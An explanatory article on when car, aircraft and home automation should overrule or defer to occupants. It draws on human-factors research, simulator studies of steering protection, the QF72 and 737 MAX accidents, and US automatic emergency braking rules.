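# When home and vehicle agents should override their occupants and when they should defer

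## What it means for a machine to overrule or defer to its occupants

Cars and homes contain more and more automation that can act against its users' wishes. A car may brake, steer or prevent the driver from starting it, a thermostat may hold a temperature that someone in the room wants to change, and a stove may switch itself off. Designers have to decide in advance what happens when the automation conflicts with what a user wants. Engineers and psychologists have studied that problem for decades, mostly in cockpits and cars.

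If a driver on a motorway starts to pull out without noticing a faster car coming up in the next lane, some Volvos will overrule the driver and steer back. According to Volvo Cars' *Steering assistance during collision risks from behind*, a page from an owner's manual, the function works between 60 and 140 km/h on roads with clear lane markings and can step in even when the driver has signalled and meant to change lanes. Lights flash in the door mirrors while the car steers, and a message then reports an automatic intervention. Volvo also reminds drivers that they are always responsible for driving safely. In the United States, NHTSA (2025), the road-safety regulator, has scheduled a similar function, "blind spot intervention", to enter its new-car ratings with model year 2027.

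The driver in this case is an *occupant*, meaning anyone who lives in the home or rides in the vehicle, whether or not they own it or hold its account. When the car steers back, it performs a *machine override*, which means it acts against, or in place of, what the occupant is doing or asking. If the driver cancels or overpowers the steering, that is a *manual override*. If the car had detected a danger but let the driver continue, that would have been *deference*. Steering back when the next lane is clear is a *false intervention*, and doing nothing when a collision is coming is a *missed intervention*. The newest machines to raise these questions are *household agents*, software that uses a large language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce language) to interpret requests and operate devices or services for a home or car.

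### Authority, ability and responsibility

Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation*, divide "being in charge" into ability, authority and responsibility. *Ability* is the means and skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out, including resources such as time. *Authority* is what a person or machine is allowed to do, which in a conflict means the power to decide which action goes ahead. *Responsibility* is the duty someone has beforehand and the blame they receive afterwards. In a well-designed system, they argue, nobody has more authority than ability, or more responsibility than either. Their extreme example of bad design is automation that does the whole task while the human keeps all the responsibility.

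Even a partly automated car can take authority away from a driver who remains responsible. Suppose the driver is pulling out to avoid a lorry that has braked hard, and the car steers back because its sensors have misjudged the position of a vehicle two lanes over. The car hits the lorry. The driver was able to avoid the crash and was doing so, but lost authority over the steering for a second or two. Under the terms of the manual, the driver is still responsible.

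The reverse mismatch occurs when a person has full authority but no real ability to use it. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, doubt that it is wise to blame operators who had almost no time to act merely because the designers had given them full authority. Flemisch and colleagues met this problem in HAVEit, a European research project on automated driving. Their design let the car take over in emergencies too fast for human reactions, but the driver could still take back control when least fit to use it. They knowingly accepted this inconsistency because the law required that drivers could always override the automation.

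Aviation law has a similar gap. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett points out that US rules hold the pilot in command legally responsible for a flight no matter how much automation is used, even if the pilot is flying remotely.

### The range of responses

A machine whose sensors pick up a problem has more choices than obeying or taking over. In rough order of force, they are:

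| Response | In the lane-change case | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | A light in the mirror shows a car in the next lane | Driver |
| Warn | A buzzer sounds as the driver starts to pull out | Driver |
| Ask for confirmation | A car that changes lanes on command waits for a second command | Driver |
| Resist (soft protection) | The steering wheel stiffens | Driver, with some effort |
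| Block (hard protection) | The car disregards the turn of the wheel | Machine |
| Act instead | The car steers or brakes by itself | Depends on whether the driver can overpower it |

Research on driver assistance distinguishes *soft protection*, in which the machine resists an action but the person can still force it through, from *hard protection*, in which the person cannot. UNECE, the United Nations body behind many national vehicle rules, limits how strongly emergency steering functions can resist the driver. Overriding the steering must take no more than 50 newtons of force, about what it takes to hold up a five-kilogram weight. *Subjective Acceptability of Canceling a Driver Steering Intervention during Emergency Manoeuvre* (Kuriyama, Homma and Kodaka, 2024) examines hard protection, using a driving simulator to study how people judge a car that cancels their steering while it brakes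 to avoid a crash. In a *lockout*, the machine blocks a function until someone meets a condition or a period has passed.

NHTSA distinguishes systems that only warn of a collision ahead, systems that add force when the driver brakes too gently, and systems that brake when the driver has not. Adding force hardly counts as an override, since the driver has already chosen to stop. Braking when the driver has not touched the pedal is an override, though often one the driver would welcome.

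Of a machine's possible responses, asking best allows for the chance that it has misunderstood what the person wants. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, sets out five steps for a machine that may disobey. It keeps to a standing goal, such as the handler's safety, interprets the immediate command, infers the plan behind it, checks that plan against both the standing goal and the immediate one, and mediates if they conflict. Mediation can mean proposing another plan, asking for clarification or, only if necessary, overriding the command. For example, the next turn a handler requests may be safe, but a guide robot may have data showing that the route leads to a crossing the handler cannot manage. The robot can suggest a different route at once, well before an override is needed. Mirsky grants that people may find frequent questions intrusive. There is also no time for questions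 when a car is about to hit something.

### Refusing and acting unasked

*Refusal* means that the machine declines to carry out a command and otherwise leaves things as they are, whereas acting unasked changes the situation. Mirsky describes guide dogs doing both. A guide dog stays put if it is told to go forward when a vehicle is near, and it pulls the handler away from an obstacle in the road. Mirsky places the pulling at a higher level of autonomy because the dog briefly controls where both of them go.

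A mistaken refusal often only causes a delay, and the person can look for another way to get the thing done, whereas somebody has to reverse the effects of a mistaken action, if they can. This is a reason to demand more certainty before a machine acts than before it refuses. Lu and de Winter (2015) come close to this position in *A review and framework of control authority transitions in automated driving*, where they recommend that automation act without human consent only if its inaction would get the human hurt. Their example is a driver who has a heart attack at the wheel.

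The distinction between refusing and acting has limits. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical robot taxi that refuses to make an illegal U-turn for a passenger who needs to get to a hospital. In that case, the refusal itself may do the harm. In a moving car, "leaving things as they are" is also not well defined. If the driver turns the wheel, the car can refuse by ignoring the input or act by steering back, and the driver ends up in the same lane either way.

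### Two kinds of error

Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, sorts a driver's possible actions into those the situation requires, those it allows and those it rules out. A driver can then go wrong by omission, failing to do what is required (such as braking when the car ahead slows sharply), or by commission, doing what is ruled out (such as pulling out in front of a faster car). A machine can warn the driver about either error. If it goes further, it has to supply the missing action or prevent the wrong one.

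Braking and lane changes differ in what the machine has to detect. For braking, in Inagaki and Sheridan's account, the computer first checks the traffic and then whether the driver is braking, which is easy to measure. For a lane change, it must first infer the driver's intention early, for instance from more frequent glances at the mirror, and then check whether the lane is free. The computer is therefore more likely to misjudge what the driver is doing in a lane change.

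They then work out how well each response prevents a collision when the driver really is about to pull out into danger. If the computer's two checks fail independently of each other, the chance is:

P(collision avoided) = P(computer detects the lane change) × P(computer recognises the danger) × P(driver gives up the manoeuvre)

The last factor is 1 under hard protection, because the driver has no choice, and usually lower with a warning or a stiff steering wheel. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of the two checks succeeds 90% of the time. Hard protection then prevents 81% of these collisions, while a warning that two-thirds of drivers heed prevents 54%.

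False interventions weaken the result's apparent support for blocking. When the lane is free and the driver wants to use it, the chance of a wrong response is P(computer detects the lane change) × P(computer reports danger where there is none), whether the response is a warning, a stiff wheel or a block. But the harm differs. A false warning annoys the driver, a stiff wheel makes the driver work harder, and a block prevents a manoeuvre that was safe and may have been necessary.

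People also seem to feel differently about the two errors. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture from simulator experiments that drivers accept a machine that does what they failed to do but are reluctant to accept one that prohibits what they want to do. Volvo's function can do both, since the same movement of the wheel corrects a distracted driver who drifts and overrules an attentive one who has signalled.

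### Must the person be in command?

The traditional answer comes from aviation and is called *human-centred automation*. The National Academies, following the NASA researcher Charles Billings, define it as automation that works cooperatively with human operators towards stated objectives. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991) starts from the axiom that the human operator bears ultimate responsibility for safety. US regulations therefore give the pilot in command practically unlimited authority, and Billings concludes that the human must be in command. He reasons that pilots must be involved in order to command, and informed in order to be involved. They must also be able to monitor the automation, so it must behave predictably.

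Billings also gave practical reasons: aircraft and computers fail in ways that no designer foresaw, and people can improvise. Unlike the argument from responsibility, this one depends on what computers could do in 1991, when Billings wrote that they learned and responded to new situations only in narrow domains.

Road law contains the same idea. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to have the vehicle under control in all circumstances. Inagaki objects that giving people authority does not remove their limits. They get distracted, misread warnings, and sometimes understand the danger but have no time left to respond. If the human must always be in command, a computer that detects late braking can sound an alarm but cannot intervene to prevent a crash. Inagaki concludes that the machine may sometimes take authority briefly, on its own initiative, for safety.

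Much of the principle still holds when people have time to respond. Billings reports that accidents in which crews flew sound aircraft into the ground fell sharply after 1975, when airliners began to carry ground-proximity warnings, and those devices only alerted the pilots. Billings also wanted machines to monitor the human, since human failures are unpredictable too. The disagreement is about what a machine should do after a warning goes unanswered. Inagaki does not assume that the machine is right. Soft protection appeals to him and Sheridan because it lets a driver who knows better take authority back.

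### Levels of automation, overreliance and disuse

Engineers often grade machines by *level of automation*, from fully manual to fully automatic. Mirsky's scale for artificial agents, modelled on the one for cars, runs from 0 (a factory arm that repeats fixed motions) through 2 (a robot vacuum that needs help with new obstacles) to 5 (a system that runs a farm without human oversight). These levels measure how much of the work a machine does, but not whether the machine or the person prevails when they disagree. For example, a warehouse robot at Mirsky's level 4 works alone all day, but a supervisor can redirect it at any moment.

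*Overreliance* means leaving a task to a machine that cannot be trusted with it. Inagaki distinguishes it from overtrust, the mistaken belief that the machine can be trusted. Japanese authorities worried that drivers would stop watching the road if cars performed every safety action for them, so makers presented automatic emergency braking as a way to soften collisions, not to avoid them. Inagaki doubts that this worry applies to emergency braking. Drivers get some rest by relying on cruise control, but emergency braking lasts only a few seconds, which gives them no rest and no time to step in if it fails.

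*Disuse* is the opposite failure: people switch off, bypass or ignore automation that would have helped them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) on emergency lane-keeping takes this risk into account. Drivers may lawfully cross dashed lines, and current systems struggle to tell whether they mean to. Needless corrections might lead drivers to turn the system off, so the Commission requires only a warning at dashed lines. If the manufacturer lets drivers switch off the whole system, doing so must take at least two deliberate actions, and the system must come back on each time the driver starts the car. A weaker system may well protect more people than a stronger one if drivers are less likely to disable it.

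### Who else has a stake

Most real conflicts have more than two sides. Other occupants may want something different from the person giving the command, or may bear the consequences of it. People outside have no controls. When NHTSA consulted on its car ratings, cyclists' organisations and others urged it to consider the safety of people outside the vehicle. The owner may be someone else, as when a taxi passenger wants to drive off-road, which would damage the taxi. The manufacturer sets the machine's rules and has an interest in who gets blamed. A utility may want to turn down air conditioning when the grid is under strain. The state writes the traffic laws and decides how easily an occupant may switch off protections such as lane-keeping.

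Slavkovik and colleagues use these interests to decide which refusals a user should be able to override. The user may insist on a command that endangers only themselves, but not on one that endangers other people, who have not consented to the risk. In an emergency, the user may also insist on a command that would damage the machine, though the researchers ask whose machine it is. A user who insists has to accept liability for the result, which would again make the person with authority over the decision responsible for it.

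The scheme is tidy, but some cases don't fit it well. Users can override a refusal that protects only themselves, yet the paper also says that a blind person should not be able to order a robot guide dog into the path of a car. Users can also override a refusal on legal grounds if they understand the violation and accept liability, but many traffic laws protect other people. An illegal U-turn might be harmless on an empty street but could injure a cyclist on a busy one, and the user's acceptance of liability would not prevent the injury.

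## Limits an operator can and cannot exceed: airliners and steering experiments

Airliner manufacturers had to choose between hard and soft protection decades before carmakers did. A modern airliner's computers help keep it inside its *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it flies safely. In a "fly-by-wire" Airbus, computers convert the pilot's stick inputs into movements of the control surfaces, and in normal operation the pilot cannot exceed the main limits. For example, the aircraft will not bank past 67 degrees, however far the pilot pushes the stick sideways. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel starts to resist at a bank of about 35 degrees, but the pilot can roll further by pushing harder.

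Hard limits let a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead pull the stick all the way back without stalling the aircraft or overloading the wings. Soft limits let the pilot overload the aircraft on purpose if the alternative is hitting the mountain. *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System* (Muslim and Itoh, 2021) traces the hard and soft steering systems that researchers now test in cars to this choice in aviation.

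### When the sensors are wrong

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 carrying 303 passengers from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send out false values. Some were for the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Two minutes after the false values began, the flight computers reacted to them by pitching the nose down, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). The other two units were still working correctly, an interim ATSB report noted, but the computers had failed to filter out some of the bad data.

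Nothing was wrong with the aircraft's path before its computers commanded the first dive. The command lasted less than two seconds, but FlightGlobal reports that it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling, and that a milder dive followed nearly three minutes later. The aircraft lost 650 feet in the first dive, according to Aviation Safety Network, an accident database. At least 110 passengers were injured.

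*Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* (Australian Aviation, 2011) reports that the investigators knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, and that Airbus redesigned the algorithm. This kind of false intervention was therefore rare, but to judge whether the protection was worth having, we would also need to know how many accidents it prevented over the same hours.

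The Boeing 737 MAX had a different kind of nose-down function, software called MCAS that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Boeing added it because the engines were heavier and sat further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. AVweb's *Lion Air* explains that MCAS acted only when pilots flew by hand with the flaps up, and that it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack vanes.

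On Lion Air Flight 610, that vane was an improperly calibrated replacement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Its reading was wrong by 21 degrees, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS also contributed to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157.

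Pilots could overpower MCAS. A switch on the control wheel moved the stabiliser back, and two other switches cut the power to its motor. But Boeing had not told airlines or pilots that MCAS existed. The crew that flew the same Lion Air aircraft the day before met the same fault and landed safely, apparently thanks to a third pilot riding in the cockpit, as Anchorage Daily News recounts in *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 Max design, certification* (2019). That crew used the checklist for a runaway stabiliser, but nobody recorded this in the logs for the next crew. The official Indonesian report, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, lists the missing entry and the reliance on a single sensor among nine contributing factors.

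The MAX crews therefore had the formal authority to override the system but lacked the knowledge to use it, which is the mismatch of authority and ability that Flemisch and colleagues warn against. The Qantas crew could do little about a command that lasted under two seconds, but they had 37,000 feet in which to recover and the command did not keep returning. The harm done by a false intervention depended partly on whether the pilots could formally override the machine, but also on how long the intervention lasted, whether it came back, and whether the crew understood what was happening.

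### Warning, stiff wheel or cancelled steering

Accidents are too rare and too varied to show which form of protection works best, but researchers can put many people through the same hazard in a driving simulator. In *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (2012), Itoh and Inagaki had drivers change lanes while another car was in their blind spot. They compared an audible warning, a steering wheel that became harder to turn (soft protection) and a system that cancelled the driver's steering (hard protection).

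Hard protection prevented the most collisions. The heavier wheel did about as well as the warning, perhaps because drivers who believed the lane was clear pushed through the resistance, as they would have ignored a buzzer. The drivers found hard protection as acceptable as the other two.

Earlier experiments had found less acceptance. Inagaki and Sheridan describe drivers who were reluctant to be blocked even though the researchers had programmed the computer never to make a mistake. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai found in *Support by Warning or by Action* that people accepted action on the machine's initiative as long as it could not surprise them. The difference may lie in what the driver can see. A driver who has checked the mirror and judged that an approaching car is far enough away has a reason to resent the block, whereas a driver who cannot see a car in the blind spot has made no judgment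 about it for the block to contradict.

### The tanker

The case against hard protection is that the machine may not have detected every hazard. Inagaki (稲垣, 2018), in *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる* ("Can machines prevent accidents caused by human error?"), imagines a driver behind a petrol tanker that suddenly brakes hard. Even full braking will not stop the car in time, so the driver swerves into the next lane without time to check for traffic behind. Another vehicle is coming up in that lane, so the car cancels the steering and continues straight towards the tanker. The startled driver turns the wheel harder, to no effect, and may hit the tanker while still trying to work out what has gone wrong. With soft protection, the driver could have forced the wheel round and risked a collision in the next lane.

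The example depends on the difference between a *mistake*, where someone carries out a wrong intention, and a *slip*, where someone does something they did not intend. A driver who pulls out in front of another car may not have seen it, which would be a mistake. Or the driver may have seen it and judged it far enough away, or decided that only steering would avoid an obstacle ahead. The wheel moves the same way in all of these cases, and Inagaki considers it impossible for a machine to tell them apart reliably.

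Slips can be easier to recognise. If a driver in a car park stamps on the accelerator, they most likely meant to brake. Inagaki therefore accepts a hard protection device there that blocks the acceleration and applies the brakes. For lane changes, Inagaki calls soft protection the safer choice and accepts that a driver who really has made a mistake will sometimes crash.

In *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions*, Alzamili (2020), who also publishes as Husam Muslim, tested 48 drivers in a simulator, in a situation much like the tanker's. Half the drivers used one system and half used another. Both systems reacted when the driver steered towards a vehicle that was within five metres or two seconds of a collision. The haptic system, which works through touch, sounded an alert and raised the resistance of the wheel from 1 to 9.6 newton-metres,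 which the driver could overcome. The other system disconnected the steering wheel from the tyres and kept the car in its lane, while the driver still controlled the speed. It sounded tones when it took over the steering and when it was about to hand it back.

Each driver met four hazards. Two involved a car in the blind spot, where the systems could detect it. In the third, a fast car came up from behind, and the systems could not detect it. In the fourth, a motorcycle in the blind spot triggered the systems, and the slow vehicle ahead then stopped suddenly. The systems could not detect the stopped vehicle, and a driver could hardly avoid it by braking alone.

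| Collisions out of 48 hazardous events | Haptic system | Cancelled steering |
|---|---|---|
| Side collision, hazard within the system's design | 6 | 0 |
| Rear-end collision, hazard within the system's design | 1 | 3 |
| Side collision, hazard outside the system's design | 23 | 20 |
| Rear-end collision, hazard outside the system's design | 9 | 20 |

Cancelling the driver's steering prevented every side collision when the system could detect the hazard. When it could not, drivers with cancelled steering hit the vehicle ahead more than twice as often as drivers with the stiff wheel. They also braked later and turned the wheel further during the intervention, as Inagaki's account of the startled driver would predict. In an earlier experiment, which Muslim and Itoh (2016) describe in *Sharing of control for avoiding collisions*, drivers had more collisions when the traffic changed suddenly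 while a system was assisting them.

In total, drivers had 39 collisions with the haptic system and 43 with cancelled steering. The totals are close because half of the hazards Alzamili chose were ones the systems were not designed to handle. If such hazards make up a much smaller share in real traffic, the comparison would shift in favour of cancelling the steering. Drivers preferred cancelled steering for hazards the system could handle and the haptic system for those it could not.

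### Matching the force to what the driver can see

Alzamili's next experiment tested a compromise, an adaptive system that cancels the steering only when the other car is in the blind spot. When the driver can see at least part of the other car, or can see a fast car approaching from further back, the system only stiffens the wheel. Forty drivers, in four groups of ten, each faced four hazards. Muslim and Itoh report in *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems* that the group without assistance had 27 collisions in 40 events, compared with 10 with the stiff wheel, 5 with the adaptive system and none with cancelled steering. Drivers rated the adaptive system highest for trust and acceptance.

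Cancelled steering got its perfect score in an experiment where the researchers had improved the sensors and the systems could detect every hazard. The experiment could therefore measure the harm from soft protection when the driver is wrong, but not from hard protection when the driver is right.

Muslim and Itoh then tested the adaptive system with 42 drivers in four weekly sessions. Drivers had no assistance in the first session. In the second, they read a two-page description of the system and practised briefly. They spent half an hour on an illustrated manual before the test drives in the third session, and had half an hour of practical training with an instructor before the test drives in the fourth. Each session included 168 dangerous overtaking manoeuvres across all drivers.

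Crashes fell from 77 in the first session to 26, then 8, then none. Since the simulator could not register every contact, Muslim and Itoh counted any approach to within one second of a collision as a crash. Near-crashes, which came within one to two seconds of a collision, fell more slowly, from 46% of the remaining manoeuvres to 38%, 19% and 12.5%. Some early crashes happened in the blind-spot scenario, in which the driver could not override the steering. Even this hard protection needed some of the driver's cooperation, because the driver still controlled the speed.

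Drivers' average maximum steering angle during a hazard rose from 0.10 radians without assistance to 0.18 when they first used the system, which suggests that they were initially fighting or misunderstanding it. The angle then fell to 0.05 and 0.04. The average time before they braked dropped from 1.63 seconds to 0.67 over the four sessions. Trust rose between the second and third sessions and fell slightly in the fourth, although the drivers' understanding of the system was still improving. Muslim and Itoh take this as a sign that trust was settling at a more appropriate level.

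The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from training and how much from practice, because everyone went through the sessions in the same order, with the same types of hazard each time. Every intervention was justified, so over the month the drivers learned to yield to a system that was always right. They got no practice in recognising and overriding a false intervention, which is the skill that soft protection depends on.

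### Steering together

In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the machine steer through the same wheel at the same time, whereas a stiff wheel only resists the driver. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss*, compare this to two people carrying furniture. Each feels through their hands where the other is heading, and either can pull harder or give way. Drivers grip the wheel and tense their arms when they want to take charge, and relax and let the wheel turn when they are content with the machine's course.

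The machine's share comes from a motor on the steering wheel. At every moment, the automation calculates the steering angle that would keep the car on the road and clear of obstacles. The motor then applies a force according to the formula:

motor command = k₁ × (planned angle − actual angle) + k₂ × (that difference added up over time)

If the driver holds the wheel away from the planned angle, the motor pushes back, and it pushes harder the larger the difference is and the longer it lasts. Two constants in the software, k₁ and k₂, set how hard it pushes, and changing them can be enough to turn soft protection into hard protection. Bhardwaj and colleagues set them at 40 and 80 for shared control, so that drivers could easily override the motor. For a version in which the machine took over to avoid an obstacle, they raised the constants to 55 and 100, which was enough to take control of the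 wheel from the driver.

They tested these two schemes and an autopilot that the driver could switch off with a button. Eleven people drove a simulated course at 36 km/h. Each run had ten obstacles, which came into view about four seconds ahead. The driver could not see two of them and the automation could not detect another two, so either one driving alone would hit 20% of the obstacles.

| Share of obstacles hit | Haptic shared control | Autopilot with off button | Machine takes over |
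|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable by both | 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Invisible to the driver | 4.5% | 6.1% | 28.8% |
| Undetected by the automation | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| All obstacles | 1.8% | 3.0% | 6.7% |

The overall differences between the schemes were not statistically significant. The difference was significant for obstacles that the driver could not see, which is surprising because a machine takeover ought to help most there. When the car avoided these obstacles, it left the centre of the road about 9 metres before them if the machine took over, and about 12 metres before them under shared control. Bhardwaj and colleagues interpret a late departure as a sign that the driver was not ready to give up or take over control, which may help explain the result. A driver who sees an empty road and feels the wheel suddenly turn is likely to hold on to it. Under shared control, the driver has been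 steering together with the machine all along.

When a driver and the automation share the steering but follow different paths, they pull against each other, and the result can be worse than either path. To reduce such conflicts, the researchers had the automation plan each new path from the current position of the steering wheel. Even so, drivers in all three schemes occasionally hit obstacles that both they and the automation could detect, although neither had hit these when driving alone.

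### When the odds justify an intervention

The choice between intervening and deferring can be put as a comparison of expected costs. Let p be the probability that the operator is wrong, given everything the machine has measured. If the machine defers, it makes a missed intervention with probability p. If it intervenes, it makes a false intervention with probability 1 − p. Assuming that an intervention works, and that the right choice costs nothing, the machine should intervene when:

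p × cost of a missed intervention > (1 − p) × cost of a false intervention

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > cost of a false intervention ÷ (cost of a missed intervention + cost of a false intervention)

Suppose, for illustration, that a missed intervention lets the car sideswipe another, a harm of 10, and that a false one keeps it heading toward a stopped tanker, a harm of 40. The machine should then intervene only if p, the probability that intervention is needed, is above 40 ÷ (10 + 40), or 0.8. At p = 0.7, the expected harm is 7 from deferring and 12 from intervening. At p = 0.9, it is 9 from deferring and 4 from intervening. On an open road, where a false intervention merely makes the driver wait for the next gap, its harm might be 1, and the threshold would fall to about 0.09.

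Inagaki and Sheridan do not weigh how bad each outcome would be, and their formulas take as given whether the lane is dangerous or safe. The rule instead needs p, the probability that the lane change is dangerous when the machine has reported danger, which depends heavily on how common dangerous lane changes are. If 10 of 1,000 lane changes are dangerous, a machine that catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly objects to 1% of the safe ones will object correctly 9 times and wrongly about 10 times. That makes p only about 0.48, which is more than enough to justify a block on the open road but far too low to justify one with a tanker braking ahead. To raise p to 0.8, the machine would have to cut its false reports from 1 in 100 safe lane changes to about 1 in 440.

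Inagaki and Sheridan explain why such an improvement is hard to achieve. Engineers tend to be conservative and allow more false alarms than missed detections, and no single threshold suits drivers who differ in skill and sense of risk. The machine could collect more data before it decides, but a later warning leaves the driver less time to react. Waiting does less harm when the system steers by itself, since it does not have to allow for human reaction time.

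Soft protection changes the calculation because the driver's reaction reflects information that the machine lacks. If the losses are still 10 and 40, and a stiff wheel makes two-thirds of the drivers who are wrong give up but only a quarter of those who are right, soft protection has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.6 and 0.9. Below that range the machine should leave the driver alone, and above it hard protection is better. The advantage disappears if drivers who are right give up as readily as those who are wrong, and Muslim and Itoh's month of justified interventions could have trained people to do that.

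The adaptive system roughly applies the same logic. It cancels the steering when a driver steers towards a car in the blind spot, because the driver is probably unaware of the car and p is high. If the driver can see the other car, they may have a reason for moving over, so p is lower and the system only stiffens the wheel. However, the design doesn't account for the road ahead. A machine can be 99% certain that there is a car in the next lane and still be wrong to block the lane change, because p concerns the driver's whole decision and the machine has checked only one part of it.

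The machine's estimate of p is also only as good as its sensors. MCAS acted on one vane's reading as if it were certain. The 737 MAX carried a second vane, and comparing the two would have shown that at least one was wrong.

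## Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not braked, or has not braked hard enough. It can brake sooner than a driver who needs a second or more to react.

### From detection to full braking

AEB works in steps:

1. Sensors such as cameras and radar measure the distance to a vehicle or pedestrian ahead and how fast the gap is closing.
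2. If a collision may be imminent, the car warns the driver with a light and a sound, and sometimes a vibration.
3. If the driver brakes too gently, the car adds braking force.
4. If the driver does not brake, the car applies the brakes by itself.
5. While the car is braking, the driver can usually cancel it by pressing the accelerator hard or steering sharply.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), which will make AEB compulsory on new light vehicles in the United States, treats the first four steps as one system. The fifth step is clearest in Europe, where UN Regulation No. 152 requires carmakers to give drivers a way to interrupt both the warning and the braking. Drivers can do this with any deliberate action that shows they are aware of the emergency.

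AEB is a soft protection in most cars, meaning the driver can override it, but pressing the accelerator can be as ambiguous as turning the wheel. The driver may be trying to get clear of a level crossing, or may have hit the wrong pedal in a panic.

### The time budget

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) when a stationary obstacle appears 50 metres ahead, and the brakes can slow the car at 8 m/s². Braking from speed v at a rate a takes a distance of v² ÷ 2a, which here is about 48 metres. If the car brakes immediately, it stops with less than two metres to spare. If braking starts after a delay t, and d is the distance to the obstacle, the car hits it at:

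impact speed = √(v² − 2a × (d − v × t))

| Delay before full braking | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Stops after 48 m |
| 0.3 seconds | Hits the obstacle at 37 km/h |
| 0.5 seconds | Hits it at 50 km/h |
| 1 second | Hits it at 73 km/h |
| 1.5 seconds | Hits it at 91 km/h |

A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 42 of the 50 metres before braking. Braking hard over the remaining 8 metres removes only about a sixth of the car's kinetic energy, so a warning at 50 metres would be almost useless even to an alert driver. The case for a machine override is clearer here than in any other conflict between driver and car.

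If the obstacle had appeared 90 metres ahead, the same driver would have had just enough room to stop without help. The machine can prevent a crash that this driver cannot when the obstacle appears between about 48 and 90 metres away. At shorter distances it can only reduce the speed of the impact, and at longer ones a warning may be enough. Real systems need time to recognise the obstacle and build up pressure in the brakes, but at the original distance even a machine that took 0.3 seconds would hit the obstacle at 37 km/h, compared with 91 km/h for the driver.

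### Crashes prevented

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, estimated in 2020 that AEB halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle ahead. In 2022 it estimated that pedestrian-detecting systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 25 to 27%. NHTSA cites both figures in its rule. In the United States in 2019, nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles killed 1,798 people and injured 574,000, and cars killed 6,272 pedestrians.

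Those estimates come from cars with older systems, which carmakers fitted voluntarily. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), the pledge required only that, in tests at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h), the system reduce the car's speed by 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do much better. In its response to carmakers' petitions, NHTSA (2024) reports IIHS tests in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share of cars that avoided it on every run rose from 10% for model year 2023 to 56% for model year 2024.

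Halving crashes does not necessarily halve deaths. Most deaths and injuries happen above 40 km/h, faster than the speeds the voluntary pledge covers, and 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

### What the US standard requires

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, or FMVSS 127, is meant to close those gaps. The government publishes the current text online as eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. Cars must warn and brake for a vehicle ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and for a pedestrian between 10 and 73 km/h. They must also avoid all contact in track tests, which for a vehicle ahead are:

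| Vehicle ahead | Test speed if the driver does not brake | Test speed if the driver brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 10–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | 70–100 km/h |
| Braking, starting 12–40 m ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | 50 or 80 km/h |

In the tests with driver braking, a controller presses the brake about one second after the warning. At 100 km/h the car covers 28 metres in that second. Pedestrian tests use mannequins in daylight and in the dark. All the tests take place on a dry, level track without rain or fog.

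The standard requires the car to brake by itself at 100 km/h, the speed of the inattentive driver in the time-budget example. But its strictest tests, which forbid contact when the driver doesn't brake, stop at 80 km/h. The standard lets carmakers decide exactly when the car should warn the driver and when it should brake.

NHTSA estimated that each year the rule would save at least 362 lives, prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries, and cost $354 million. The agency expected carmakers to meet the standard mostly by upgrading software, with about 5% of vehicles needing an additional radar.

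### The proposal to move the deadline

The 2024 rule gave carmakers until 1 September 2029 to comply, and small manufacturers a year longer. Several carmakers and their trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to relax it. The Alliance pointed out that in NHTSA's tests, fewer than half of the cars avoided the vehicle ahead on every run once speeds reached 64 km/h. No car avoided the pedestrian on every run at 65 km/h in the dark.

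Petitioners asked NHTSA to allow occasional failures, for instance by passing a car that avoids contact in five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused in November 2024. It argued that its older brake standard allows repeated runs because human test drivers vary, whereas driver skill does not affect an AEB test. It also cited one car that avoided nearly every collision even though it wasn't designed to meet the AEB standard, and its legal power to set standards that force carmakers to develop technology.

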